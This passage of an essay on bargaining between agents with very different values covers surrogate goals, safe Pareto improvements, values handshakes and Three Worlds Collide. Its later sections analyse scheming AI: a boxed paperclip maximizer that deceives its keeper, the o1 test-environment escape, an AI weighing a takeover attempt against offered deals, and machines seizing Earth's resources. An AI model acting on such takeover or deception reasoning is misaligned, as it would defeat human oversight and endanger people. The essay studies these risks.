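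2. Humans who value the gravel at 0 can pretend to value it at 4. They will then sell it half the time for at least 4 bars, so the rule must give them at least 2 as well.
3. Each side is in this tempting position half the time. The rule therefore has to hand out at least 1 + 1 = 2 bars on average, but the sales create only 1.75.

The rule is a quarter of a bar short, and only an outsider could make up the difference. With some other figures, there is no shortfall. For example, if the gravel were worth either 0 or 2 bars to the humans, honesty would cost 1.5 bars and the sales would create 2.25, which is enough to cover it.

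Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such solution exists when the values the two sides place on the goods can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. If a buyer and a seller each know only what the goods are worth to themselves, no rule can bring about every worthwhile sale while also making honesty each side's best strategy, leaving neither side expecting a loss, and using no outside money.

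The loss may be bearable. If each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the sale happens under the best possible rule only when the buyer's figure is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. This misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

When values are hidden, wanting something more can be a disadvantage. Manea and Maskin (2020) give an example in which a seller names a price without knowing how much the buyer values the goods. Suppose the goods cost the seller nothing and are worth either 3 or 7 to the buyer, with equal chances. The seller does best by asking for 7 and selling half the time, which creates an average combined gain of 3.5. If the keener buyer valued the goods at only 5, the seller would ask for 3 and always sell, and the average combined gain would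 rise to 4.

Inspecting each other's designs would help if it let the two sides prove how much they value the gravel. Humans who value it at 4 bars would want to prove it, since that would raise the price, so the sorters could infer that humans who prove nothing value it at 0. Sorters who value it at 1 would likewise prove it, and the humans could identify the other sorters by their silence. The two sides would then know the size of the gain and would only have to agree on how to split it.

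The inspectors would have to look at more than goals, though. A paperclip maximizer's goal is well known, but it can hide how many paperclips it could make without the deal, which depends on its mines and factories. It might also refuse an inspection that would reveal where its defences are weak. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton point out that research on agents that read each other's programs had neglected private information, and they study agents that disclose it conditionally. As in the one-shot dilemma, inspection and disclosure are useless if an agent can show one design and run another.

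### Spoiling heaps

An agent that proves what it values also shows others how to hurt it. The sorters are an easy target, since anyone can spoil a heap of 103 pebbles by adding one more. Suppose a paperclip maximizer threatens to spoil 100 heaps unless the sorters give up an iron mine they could use to build 40 heaps. If they believe the threat, they will prefer to give up the mine, since losing 40 heaps is better than losing 100.

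The maximizer has nothing against heaps, and spoiling them takes time that it could spend making wire. To be believed, it has to bind itself to carry out the threat. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a driver makes a commitment by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. (The Center is a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.)

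The sorters' obvious defence against threats is to become agents that never give in to them. If the maximizer knows they won't give in, it has nothing to gain by threatening them. But threats are often hard to tell from offers to trade. A guard who says "pay me or I'll stop protecting your heaps" might be making either.

Other agents can be stubborn too. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands clashed, but then each would have a reason to demand more. A third option, as with unfair offers, is to give in to threats at random, just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If someone threatens them anyway, the sorters will sometimes refuse and lose their heaps.

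### Something harmless to threaten

Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed a different defence in 2016. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. The first public account of Oesterheld's idea was Baumann's 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out that threat, he will make the sphere and she will still be alive.

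The added concern is called a surrogate goal. Suppose the sorters give in to 70 per cent of threats like the maximizer's. They lose an average of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 heaps per threat. If the maximizer threatens the surrogate goal instead, and they give in just as often, they lose an average of 0.7 × 40 = 28 heaps per threat. The maximizer still gets the mine 70 per cent of the time, so it loses nothing by switching.

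The surrogate has to be about as easy to threaten as the original. Alice's sphere would be a bad choice for the sorters because it would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, and a threatener would find it much easier to drop pebbles on heaps. The sorters would do better to care about a hundred empty bowls, and to hate finding a pebble in a bowl as much as they hate losing a heap. If the bowls were easier to attack than the heaps, the sorters would attract more threats. If the bowls were harder to attack, threateners might punish the sorters for the change, and Baumann warns that this punishment would target the original goal. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

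The plan could also go wrong if the sorters waste their days guarding bowls, which they might do unless they object to pebbles in bowls only when someone puts them there to carry out a threat. The maximizer might also threaten the bowls and the heaps together. To discourage this, Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can make a bigger sphere. The maximizer must also believe in the new goal. Once the sorters really have it, they have a reason to keep it secret, so they should announce it before they make the change.

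Yudkowsky objects that the new goal is not reflectively stable. An agent that now cares about bowls has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann doesn't consider this fatal, since the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. But caring about keeping them would work against the agent if it later found a good reason to change them.

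Researchers have begun to test surrogate goals on language models. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a rival threatens to spend \$100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, she threatens to burn the \$100 instead. The researchers wanted Bob's AI agent to give in to both threats equally often.

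Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Extra training worked well, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. In the first, the model checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in.

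The researchers also checked 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt procedure changed the models' choices in these by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the specially trained models. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. The experiments tested the targets of threats, but not whether a threatener would really switch to burning money.

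### Better off whatever happens

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a term that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how two sides bargain that leaves both at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would otherwise have happened.

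*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken. Suppose humans and sorters both claim a quarry, and each can insist or yield. The table lists the humans' utility first, and the arrows show how an agreement changes the results.

| | Sorters insist | Sorters yield |
|---|---|---|
| Humans insist | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
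| Humans yield | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

The two sides agree to write "insist" or "yield" on slips of paper, and the two slips together determine what they actually do. The improvement comes from letting the sorters hand over everything at the quarry, which they would never choose in the original game because it would give the humans 8 and the sorters 0. Under the agreement, if the humans write "insist" and the sorters write "yield", the sorters can hand everything over and the humans can give 3 back, leaving the humans with 5 and the sorters with 3. If both write "insist", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real fight, and otherwise both yield. Each side's expected payoff is then −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

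Every utility $v$ in the original game has become

$$0.5v + 2.5$$

so each number has moved halfway towards 5. This only stretches and shifts the two scales, so each side should write down whatever it would have done in the original game. Whatever they write, neither does worse than before. It may seem perverse to keep a 5/12 chance of a fight when they could simply cancel it. But if insisting became safe, both sides would insist more often, and the agreement would no longer be an improvement whatever they did.

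The example depends on both sides trusting the lottery and having a form of payment that both value. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe improvements were much more common with payments than with earlier methods.

DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk also describes how renegotiation could improve outcomes. For example, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree to fight without the device if the talks fail. Or they could agree to abide by the result of a simulated war. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

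DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. An agent that expects conflict to be less harmful may demand more, like a driver who takes more risks after buying insurance. An agent may therefore join only if the other side's demands don't depend on whether the agent joins. The two sides might also insist on different improvements, which would leave them with another bargaining problem.

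*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate. Under its scheme, no agent does worse than it would by conceding everything to the other side. But each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and must not expect others to bargain harder against agents that join the scheme. Both assumptions are open questions in the agenda.

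It also warns that people could accidentally rule out these agreements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would block safe improvements. Its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even after a lot of explanation.

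### Paperclips and thumbtacks

A deal can also fail because the balance of power changes. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a way around this. Humans build an AI to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both can predict that the paperclip maker would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as one agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, because if they divided the territory instead, each would have to worry about the other growing stronger. Writers on AI alignment call such a merger a values handshake.

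After the merger, nobody is left who wants to break the deal. The new agent would protect its compromise goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It could also use each metal for the purpose that metal suits best, and outsiders could not turn one half against the other.

The compromise is harder to write down than it looks. The obvious formula for $p$ paperclips and $t$ thumbtacks is

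$$U = 0.6p + 0.4t$$

Suppose there are 100 tonnes of steel, and count both products in tonnes. Then $t = 100 - p$, and $U = 40 + 0.2p$. $U$ is highest when $p = 100$, so the merged agent makes no thumbtacks, and the thumbtack maker would have done better to fight. If someone then invents a thumbtack that does the same job with half the steel, each tonne of steel adds 0.8 to $U$ as thumbtacks and 0.6 as paperclips, so the agent makes only thumbtacks.

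Changing the weights doesn't help. If one product adds more to the sum per tonne, it gets all the steel, and if the two add exactly the same, the agent is indifferent between every possible division. The deal therefore has to fix the shares at 60 tonnes and 40, or draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that everything becomes paperclips. In expectation the lottery gives both sides what a war would give them if it destroyed nothing. (Multiplying also works. The product $p^{0.6}t^{0.4}$, a weighted version of Nash's rule, is highest at 60 and 40.)

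A weighted sum works much better when the two sides want different things. In the earlier example of rock and sunlight, the merged agent would use all the rock for heaps and all the sunlight for humans whenever the sorters' goal had a weight between 1/11 and 10/11, so the two species could disagree widely about the weights and still get the best division.

The two machines also have to agree on how likely each is to win a war. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, their expected shares of 100 tonnes of steel add up to 120 tonnes. A peaceful division can then satisfy both only if they expect the war to destroy at least a sixth of the steel. Each must also be sure that the other has rewritten itself and has no unchanged copy hidden in another galaxy.

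Some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about agreements on the world after advanced AI. Before the meeting, the paperclip maker might promise 40 tonnes to avoid a destructive war. If it learns that it is certain to win with few losses, it has no reason to make the promise. This is also why the thumbtack maker needs the merger to be irreversible.

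### The Superhappies' offer

Alexander's machines accept any change to themselves as long as someone makes the paperclips. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky published online in 2009, humans receive a similar offer and strongly object to being changed.

A human starship meets two alien species near an exploded star. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the crew learn that the Babyeaters, who look like crystalline insects, eat most of their own children, who can talk and who scream as they die. The Babyeaters' ancestors took up farming before they were very intelligent, and had far more young than they could feed. Tribes punished any parent who spared a child, and honour and friendship later grew out of the emotions behind this custom. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means "to eat children". They now have the technology to limit births, but they think parents who overcome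 their love for the sake of the tribe are doing something holy.

The Superhappies, who are far more advanced than the others, live for pleasure and cannot bear suffering in anyone. They propose to change all three species:

- Humans will lose the ability to feel pain, embarrassment and heartbreak.
- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious.
- The Superhappies will learn to enjoy art, humour and more complicated pleasures, to please the humans.
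- To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will also have extra infants and eat them before they become conscious.

The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies intend to change them anyway. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity goes through with the change. In the other, some of the crew blow up a second star to cut the route to Earth, killing everyone who cannot leave that star's system in time. Tropedia's fan wiki page *Three Worlds Collide* reports that Yudkowsky considers the second ending the good one, although it kills billions.

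Many of the first readers hated the offer. One called it preposterously one-sided, because alien art and jokes are worth almost nothing to humans. Another proposed blackmailing the Superhappies by threatening to blow up the star unless they changed the Babyeaters and left humans alone. A more sympathetic reader suggested switching pain off by default and letting people choose to turn it back on. This would answer one of the Superhappies' better arguments, that human children suffer before they are old enough to agree to it.

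The complaint about the art points to a difference between trading values and trading resources. When the sorters exchange sunlight for rock, they get something they can use and still want what they wanted before. The Superhappies instead offer to become creatures that humans would approve of more. A paperclip maximizer would accept such a change in return, since it doesn't care who makes the paperclips. Most people care much more about their own lives and their children's than about whether strangers in another star system have a sense of humour.

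Humans would also give up something they value for its own sake. Many people want to remain able to grieve for a friend, even though grief hurts. They would probably be glad of the change afterwards, but that is no reason to agree to it now, as with Gandhi's murder pill.

Repeated deals make the difference larger. One reader wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and changing a little for each. Suppose an agent merges with ten partners in turn, each as strong as the agent has become by then, and each merger gives the partner's goal half the weight in the new goal. The agent's original goal then has a share of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about a thousandth. The merged agent also controls about a thousand times as much as the original did, so a paperclip maximizer ends up with as many paperclips as before. But a person whose character was only a thousandth human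 would have little reason to see the larger empire as compensation.

Some readers thought humans should accept the deal. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that the Superhappies have friends, invent things and are curious about strangers, so the usual objection to a life of pure pleasure, that it would leave these things out, doesn't apply to them. This is a good argument that a Superhappy life is worth living, but a weaker one for accepting a deal that requires humans to have infants and eat them.

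### Abhorrent and pointless goals

Humans find the Babyeaters' goal abhorrent and the pebble sorters' goal pointless, and this affects what they can trade. Humans would lose a planet by giving it to either species, but if they gave it to the Babyeaters, they would also have to live with what happened there, and many people would give up several more planets to prevent it. A merged goal with a small share for prime heaps would take some gravel and labour from humans, whereas most people would consider even a small share for eating conscious children worse than nothing.

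Paying the Babyeaters to eat fewer children might be the best deal, but it would give them a reason to have more children and ask for more money, and it would be hard to tell a sincere Babyeater from an extortionist. The Superhappies' plan to have the children eaten earlier, before they are conscious, looks like a small concession only to outsiders. The Babyeaters admire parents who overcome their love for a child, and may see no sacrifice in eating something that was never conscious.

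Persuasion looks no more promising. When a crew member suggests convincing the Babyeaters that they are wrong, the ship's psychologist warns that they have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction out of guilt. Moral arguments also cause trouble for the humans, because the Superhappies see humans much as humans see the Babyeaters. If horror at another species' way of life justifies changing it by force, the Superhappies would be justified in abolishing human pain by force.

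The sorters give humans no such reason to interfere. Humans can leave them alone with their heaps, or sell them gravel, without wishing the sorters wanted something else. A strict paperclip maximizer is even easier to deal with in this respect, because nothing horrifies it.

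## When one side is strong enough to take what it wants

In most of the deals so far, both sides had something to lose from a fight. A much stronger side may have little to lose, and it can choose between trading for what it wants and taking it. Let $T$ be what it gains by trading, $S$ what it gains by seizing the other side's property, and $C$ what the seizure costs. It trades only if

$$T \ge S - C$$

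Suppose pebble sorters with far better weapons find humans living on a gravel plain. The plain would yield 1,000 heaps, but driving the humans out would leave the sorters with 50 fewer heaps. If they traded instead, the humans' sieves and carts would help them build 10 heaps. Taking the plain brings them 950 heaps and trading brings them 10, so they take it. To change that, the humans would have to raise the sorters' losses from the seizure to 990 heaps, or live on land worth no more than 60. A high enough chance of repelling the attack would also deter the sorters. If they lose the 50 heaps whether or not they win, they prefer to trade only when their chance of winning is below 6 per cent.

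The humans could also offer a deal that is worse for themselves. If they hand over 94 per cent of the plain and go on supplying carts, the sorters get 940 + 10 = 950 heaps, as many as they would get by fighting. So the humans can keep at most 6 per cent, and they survive only if they can live on that.

The weaker side does better if it needs something the stronger side hardly wants. In the earlier example of rock and sunlight, all the rock was worth 100 to the sorters and all the sunlight only 10. If they were certain to win a war but would lose 5 by fighting it, war would be worth 110 − 5 = 105 to them. All the rock and half the sunlight is also worth 105, so the humans could keep up to half the sunlight. Nash's rule would leave the humans a quarter of it.

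Species of similar strength have much less to fear from each other. The forum post *Acausal Now* describes aliens at about our level of technology who value giant cubes. They pay human builders to make cubes, and the humans use the money to hire aliens to supply mosquito nets. The post describes this kind of trade as the normal outcome between equals, but says superintelligences probably wouldn't cooperate with humans at all.

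### Hot dogs, horses and sunlight

People who expect humans to keep a place beside much more capable machines often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo made it famous. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch.

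Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. Freedonia gains because Sylvania is less far behind in hot dogs than in buns.

The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. On the gravel plain, the sorters get 10 heaps by trading with the humans and none by leaving them alone, so the principle holds, but the sorters still take the plain. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post written in reply to Yudkowsky, traces the problem to the assumption that both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still want to give each country the work it did relatively well, but whether the Portuguese were better off would depend on what the dictator wanted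 for them.

Horses could never refuse what humans wanted from them. According to a commenter on the post, the US horse population peaked at about 20 million in 1912, fell to 4.5 million by 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. Another commenter suggests that people now keep horses for the pleasure of riding, which would mean that horses survived the car largely because humans happen to like them.

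Even when nobody uses force, a worker may earn too little to live on. Suppose a human makes carts worth 2 heaps a year and eats food grown on a field that could yield 3 heaps a year as a gravel pit. The sorters lose a heap every year by leaving the field to the human, however well they and the human divide the work. Textbook examples leave out this possibility because they assume a fixed number of workers on each side. A machine that can copy itself also has less need for anybody else's labour.

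Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent machines would not leave the Earth alone just because there is so much else in the solar system. He calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. A machine that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the light to leave a gap for us. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion is about \$77, and Arnault does not give \$77 to everyone who wants it. Nor would he buy a biscuit for \$77, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can get one for less elsewhere.

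A machine strong enough to take everything might still leave some energy for others if it already had all it could use. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which the strong can take from the weak without losing anything. The strongest agent takes its favourite goods, up to a limit on what it can consume, and the next strongest then picks from what remains. With 100 units of matter, an agent that can use only 60 leaves 40 for everyone else. The result is on the Pareto frontier even though the strong can take from the weak, so being on the frontier guarantees very little. An agent that always wants another heap of pebbles has no limit on what it can use, so if it were the strongest, it would take everything.

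Yudkowsky expects that people would keep building AIs even after making one with modest wants. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failed product and build another. He also points to a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, started a fresh copy of the target and had the copy print the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. But a persistent AI can have limited wants, so his argument depends more on the claim that at least one part of a complicated set of goals would have no limit, which is enough to make another unit of energy worth having.

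### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume, whose views on desire came up earlier, also considered what the strong owe the weak. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules of justice exist because they are useful. If everyone had more than enough of everything, nobody would have invented property. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people may take what they need to live, because the usual rules no longer protect anyone.

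Hume then imagines a species living among humans that can reason but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist us or make us feel its resentment. We would owe these creatures gentle treatment under "the laws of humanity", but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our wishes. He thinks a society requires some degree of equality, and here there would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

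These creatures cannot raise $C$ in the trade-or-take condition above zero, and they cannot make their masters keep a promise. Only compassion restrains the masters, and Hume evidently expects them to have some.

The argument offers humans little protection if they are the weak side. The pebble sorters might feel compassion, since they regretted the artworks they destroyed, but a paperclip maximizer would not. It could fully understand Hume and agree that justice towards humans would be useless to it. It would also have no reason to be gentle unless gentleness led to more paperclips.

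### The paperclip maximizer in a box

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2022 that some people misunderstand functional decision theory when they hope it could lead a paperclip maximizer to treat humans as fellow cooperators, even without compassion. An agent that follows the theory can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, but a paperclip maximizer would do so when the other side's choice depends on its own, because that gets it more paperclips. If the other player is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the maximizer defects, since the rock will "cooperate" anyway.

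Suppose the maximizer is in a box and a human has the key. With the box shut, it gets nothing. The human offers to open it in exchange for half the universe, which the maximizer will have to hand over long after anyone can make it do so. Let $h$ be the chance that the human opens the box if this machine would later pay, and $d$ the chance if it would not. An honest machine can expect $h/2$ of the universe and a traitor can expect $d$, so honesty pays only if

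$$h > 2d$$

A human who partly understands the code might see a 50 per cent chance that the AI will hand over the promised half of the universe. That works out to a quarter of the universe on average, which may seem better than waiting for the next AI to escape. But a human who reasons this way releases both honest AIs and traitors, so $h$ equals $d$, and a traitor gets twice as many paperclips as an honest AI.

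An honest machine would want the human to be able to read its mind. A dishonest one would want to look just as readable, and Soares thinks this incentive is stronger. It could also hide a password in some part of its mind that humans don't understand, and keep its word only to partners clever enough to find it. More advanced aliens could then still trade with it, while humans got nothing. (Soares thinks that in practice the machine would simply manipulate the human into opening the box, or that some bureaucracy would open it because a competitor was catching up.)

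The human would have to check both what the machine was promising and whether it would keep the promise. A promise of half the universe would be useless if the machine filled that half with vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips. Soares argues that people who could find the right concept in the machine's mind, and confirm that the promise bound the whole mind, could probably build a friendly AI and would not need the bargain.

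Some readers thought this went too far. One suggested that checking a mind might be easier than designing one, just as checking a number's factors is easier than finding them. Another said that a machine could promise to learn later what humans mean by their words. Both points have some merit, especially for machines that have read most of what humans have written. But a mind, unlike a number, might try to pass the check, and the human would still need to know that the machine's promise was sincere.

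The less the human asks for, the easier it is to make honesty worthwhile for the machine. If the human asks for a share $s$, the machine does better by being honest when $h(1-s) > d$. If that share is 1 per cent of the universe, $h$ only has to be about 1 per cent larger than $d$. If it is a single star system, which Soares estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, almost any connection between the machine's honesty and the human's choice would be enough.

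Soares answers that the machine could still be confident enough to refuse. It would need about as much evidence as 80 fair coins all landing heads, and it could get that by examining the human's brain and records and finding that the human had looked in the wrong place. But the machine would also have to be almost certain that its reasoning about the bargain contained no mistake, and it is hard to say whether any mind could be that sure.

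### Why it might spare humans anyway

One of Soares's critics thinks misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on people alive today. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a machine collecting sunlight would leave a gap for the Earth if it valued human survival more than that share of the output. A millionth is over two thousand times as much. A trillionth is too little to keep the Earth lit, but it is still about 380 trillion watts, and eight billion human bodies use about 0.8 trillion at 100 watts each.

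The boy-bird in *Orthogonality* also hoped that rich aliens would spare "a tiny fraction" of their wealth. The girl-bird replied that they would give his concerns no priority at all. Her reply is decisive for a strict paperclip maximizer, because its $w$ is zero by definition. It is less convincing for a mind with many goals, and today's AI systems look more like that.

A machine that cared slightly about humans might still care about the wrong thing. It might be satisfied with brain scans in storage, or prefer humans it had altered, as the Superhappies did. Soares thinks giving a machine real kindness is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The critic also accepts that a machine willing to devote a few resources to humans might kill huge numbers of them in a war, or while hurrying to grow.

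Others expect machines to keep the peace because fighting would waste resources. On this view, AIs could own property, sell their work and buy whatever they wanted. They would respect human property because theft would weaken laws that they also relied on. Each AI would eventually become obsolete, too, and would want the law to protect it from its successors. Humans could live on their investments, much as pensioners do now.

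A defender of this view uses mosquitoes to argue that a gap in power does not prevent trade. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in return for an end to bites, since that would take less effort than trying to exterminate them all, but mosquitoes cannot make agreements. Because humans can, a superintelligence might find that making a deal with humans takes less effort than using force.

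But the mosquitoes would be selling relief from a nuisance, and they would need little land. Humans need farms, water and a tolerable climate. The sorters would also have to weigh what they lose in a war against what they gain in every later year. Suppose trade with humans brings them 10 heaps a year, taking the land would bring them 30 instead, and a war would destroy 200. They would recover the loss in ten years, and a machine may be planning for millions. Humans could also lose their land without a war if machines kept outbidding them for it. The legal argument is strongest when there are many machines of similar strength, none of which could win alone, and when they have some reason to keep treating humans as owners.

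Someone else might trade with the machine to spare us. Soares accepts that a paperclip maximizer might save scans of human brains in case it met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. The aliens might then revive those people and give them somewhere to live. He doesn't count this as humans making a deal with the machine, because it would depend entirely on the aliens being kind.

Another hope is that the machine might suspect it was in a simulation run by humans who would reward it for sharing. Suppose that in return for half the universe, humans promise to run many copies of the machine and give them paperclips made from 1 per cent of the universe. By Soares's count, sharing gets the machine 51 per cent of the universe in paperclips, while taking everything gets it 100 per cent. Humans who own only what the machine gives them can never fully compensate it, whether they ask for half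 the universe or one planet.

Whatever humans offered in return would have to come from somewhere they had already won. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose humans keep control in one branch for every thousand in which a paperclip maximizer wins. The two sides could never communicate, but each might predict what the other would do. The surviving humans could turn a little more than a thousand planets into paperclips, on condition that the maximizers spared one planet in each of the thousand other branches. With about 10²² stars within reach, the humans would be giving up only a tiny fraction of their resources.

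Soares replies that a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, as we judge it now, does not mean that humans succeed in a thousandth of the branches. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even though we don't know what it is. If it would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses to change the outcome, the winners would have to give up about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², stars for each star they saved, and there are not that many. They would also have to guess what the machines in the other branches wanted, since some might prefer gold obelisks to paperclips. The hope therefore depends on how much quantum chance affects the fate of a civilisation, which nobody knows.

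### Deals with AIs that cannot yet win

Humans have more to bargain with while AIs are still weak. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to pay misaligned AIs to admit that they are misaligned and to cooperate. The early deals would be with AIs that conspire against their developers but have no reasonable chance of taking over the world. The proposal opens with a story set in March 2028, in which a company has automated its software engineering and its safety team is preparing for a much more capable model without knowing whether the present one is plotting against them.

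The trade-or-take condition suggests how much to offer. Suppose an AI values every unit of resources equally and gets nothing if it tries to take over and fails. Let $p$ be its chance of succeeding, $s$ the share of resources that humans offer, and $q$ the chance that they will pay. It accepts if

$$qs > p$$

An AI with a 2 per cent chance of taking over, and a 50 per cent chance of receiving what humans promise it, would want a little more than 4 per cent of everything that exists in return for not trying to take over. If its chance of taking over were 60 per cent, it would want more than everything, so deals have to be made early, while that chance is still low. The promise is also worth more to the AI if humans are still in control when they have to keep it, so accepting it gives the AI a reason to help them stay in control.

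An AI with limited wants would settle for far less. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks this makes the case for offering deals extremely strong. If one star system gives an AI 95 per cent of all the satisfaction it could get, the AI would take that star system for certain over any takeover attempt with less than a 95 per cent chance of success. So small an offer would not work on a strict paperclip maximizer, because it wants the last star as much as the first.

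In these deals the AI has to act first and trust the humans, as the human had to do with the machine in the box problem. Once it confesses, they might simply retrain it instead of keeping their side of the deal. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that an AI may doubt an offer because humans have a lot of control over what it sees and remembers, which makes it hard to tell a real offer from a test. A company that has often lied to its models in tests will find it harder to convince them that a real offer is sincere.

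One suggestion is to set up an independent foundation solely to keep promises to AIs. An AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company, and could read about the foundation's record in its training data. Another is to let the AI consider an offer where it has good evidence that nobody is watching, because it may be afraid even to think about confessing. Both ideas reduce the AI's risk, but the foundation's trustees could also break their word, and humans would still need to keep enough power to fulfill their side of the deal.

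Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, tells the news site Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI needs no inner experience to take part. It only has to respond to incentives, so a paperclip maximizer without feelings would qualify as a trading partner. If AIs did turn out to matter morally, there would be a further reason to deal with them, because people would care whether the AIs got some of what they wanted.

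*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, researchers or private funders could start on their own, partly because governments may show little interest. A small group can offer money or computing time, but it cannot promise a share of the world's resources. Forethought imagines broader preparation, in which institutions commit to honouring such agreements and AI tools help negotiate and arbitrate them. Forethought is arguing against the common view that humanity should take time to reflect before making lasting commitments. The arithmetic above supports some urgency, but promising away a large share of the future before anyone understands it would also do serious harm.

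### If humans were the strong side

Humans might one day find the pebble sorters on a planet full of useful metal. If the sorters could not defend it, humans would gain by taking the metal. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) hopes that aliens will not need to fear humans the way humans fear a paperclip maximizer, the "Clippy" of the title. He cares about how people relate to agents with different values, as well as what people do with spare matter and energy.

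By Hume's account, humans should treat the sorters gently but could not do them an injustice, and no sorter would own any heap. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this protects the weak poorly. Hume thinks people can feel for any creature but rarely act on the feeling outside a small circle of family and friends. Kindness makes a person more admirable, but the weak cannot demand it except in special cases, such as a parent's duty to a child.

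Gould (2021), in *Living in Nowheresville*, raises a related objection concerning the treatment of people with intellectual disabilities. If justice requires roughly equal power, the care they receive is a favour rather than something they are entitled to. The sorters would be in the same position. They could keep their heaps only while humans found them charming and didn't want the gravel for something else, such as a road.

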